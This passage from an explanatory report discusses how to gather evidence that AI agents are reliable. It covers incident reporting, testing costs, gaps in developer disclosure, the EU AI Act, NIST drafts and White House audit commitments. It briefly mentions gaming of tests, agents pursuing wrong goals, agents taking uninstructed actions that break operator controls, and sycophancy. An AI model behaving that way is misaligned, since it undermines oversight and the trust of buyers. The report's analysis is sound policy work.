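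Pan and colleagues' other main proposal is incident reporting. They credit aviation's system for anonymous reports of mistakes and near misses with enormous gains in safety. AI has public incident databases, but these mostly show that incidents happen, not how often. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites one database that recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. That is a rise of about 55%, so if AI use grew faster than that, recorded incidents per use fell. Pan and colleagues therefore want reports to include a measure of use, such as the number of tasks or tool calls.

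### Costs and objections

Testing can give false assurance. Developers may train for the test, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that companies could use good scores to justify releasing a system too early. An agent can also be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers consider reliability necessary but not sufficient for deployment, and still want human oversight, closed trials and monitoring in use.

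The most practical objection is expense, since a new model version may mean repeating thousands of trials. Clinical trials are slower still. The Swedish study enrolled its first women in 2021 and published these results in 2026, while developers replace language models every few months. A hospital that insisted on a five-year trial of every version would never have trial results for a current model. It could keep the same version for longer, or run one large trial and smaller checks after each update, though the smaller checks might miss a rare new failure.

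Delay can also harm people. The Swedish results imply that, among 1,000 women with breast cancer, screening with AI would find about 67 more cancers than screening without it. Some of these cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed later. But nobody could have been sure of this benefit before the trial, and the Epic model's early results had looked good too. A health service can introduce a system in a randomly chosen half of its clinics, so that some patients benefit while it collects the evidence.

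Evaluators should also compare a system with current practice rather than with perfection. A system that makes one serious error in 1,000 cases may be worth using if people doing the same work make three. Few of these requirements make sense for low-risk work, such as suggesting titles for a talk.

### What developers disclose

Buyers can't do all this testing themselves, so they depend partly on what developers publish. The Stanford HAI report compares seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, on nine capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks of safety and responsible behaviour. Developers had published 36 of the 63 possible capability results, but only 5 of the 63 possible safety and responsibility results. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5.

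Developers do test safety internally, according to the report, but they seldom publish results that outsiders can compare. Comparable results are hard to produce partly because a measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may not suit a diagnostic one. But developers have also become less open in general. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much they disclose about their models, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. One of the largest gaps is in information about what happens after release, which is what a buyer with a high-stakes use most needs.

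A published safety result also needs enough detail for a reader to judge the test. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests, and that the claim is only as sound as those tests.

### What official rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring behavioural evidence by law. For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 9 also requires testing against metrics and probability thresholds that the provider sets in advance, much as the Princeton group recommends. But the Act sets no numerical thresholds, and these articles don't mention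 sycophancy or abstention.

The original timetable applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. A buyer therefore can't assume that a product on sale in Europe in 2026 has met these duties.

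US federal guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft focuses on measuring capabilities, although NIST notes that many of its practices also suit properties such as robustness. As of early December, NIST's list of recent updates included no final version, so it isn't clear whether NIST will adopt the Princeton proposals.

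A second NIST draft, AI 200-2, is closer to what a buyer needs. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a way for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. Organisations could use it to collect behavioural evidence, but they are not required to.

Guidance for agents is less settled. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published advice on running evaluations, but it leaves problems specific to agents to other documents, including the Princeton study. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. They include keeping evidence, notifying the government and sharing information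 publicly. These practices concern behaviour, but they mainly address companies that train or test powerful agents, and much of the advice applies only after something has gone wrong.

The White House has a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the framework covers hacking capabilities. A model's hacking ability matters for national security but is weak evidence of whether it will handle a refund or a prescription properly. The government had still not published the framework in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

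On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

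An audit of internal controls can check whether a company followed its own testing procedure without measuring how often its agent breaks a rule or gives in to a mistaken user. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), written shortly before the accord, raises a related concern about earlier promises to let outside evaluators into AI companies. A buyer who receives an audit report should ask whether the auditors tested the product itself, in which configuration, and on how many cases.
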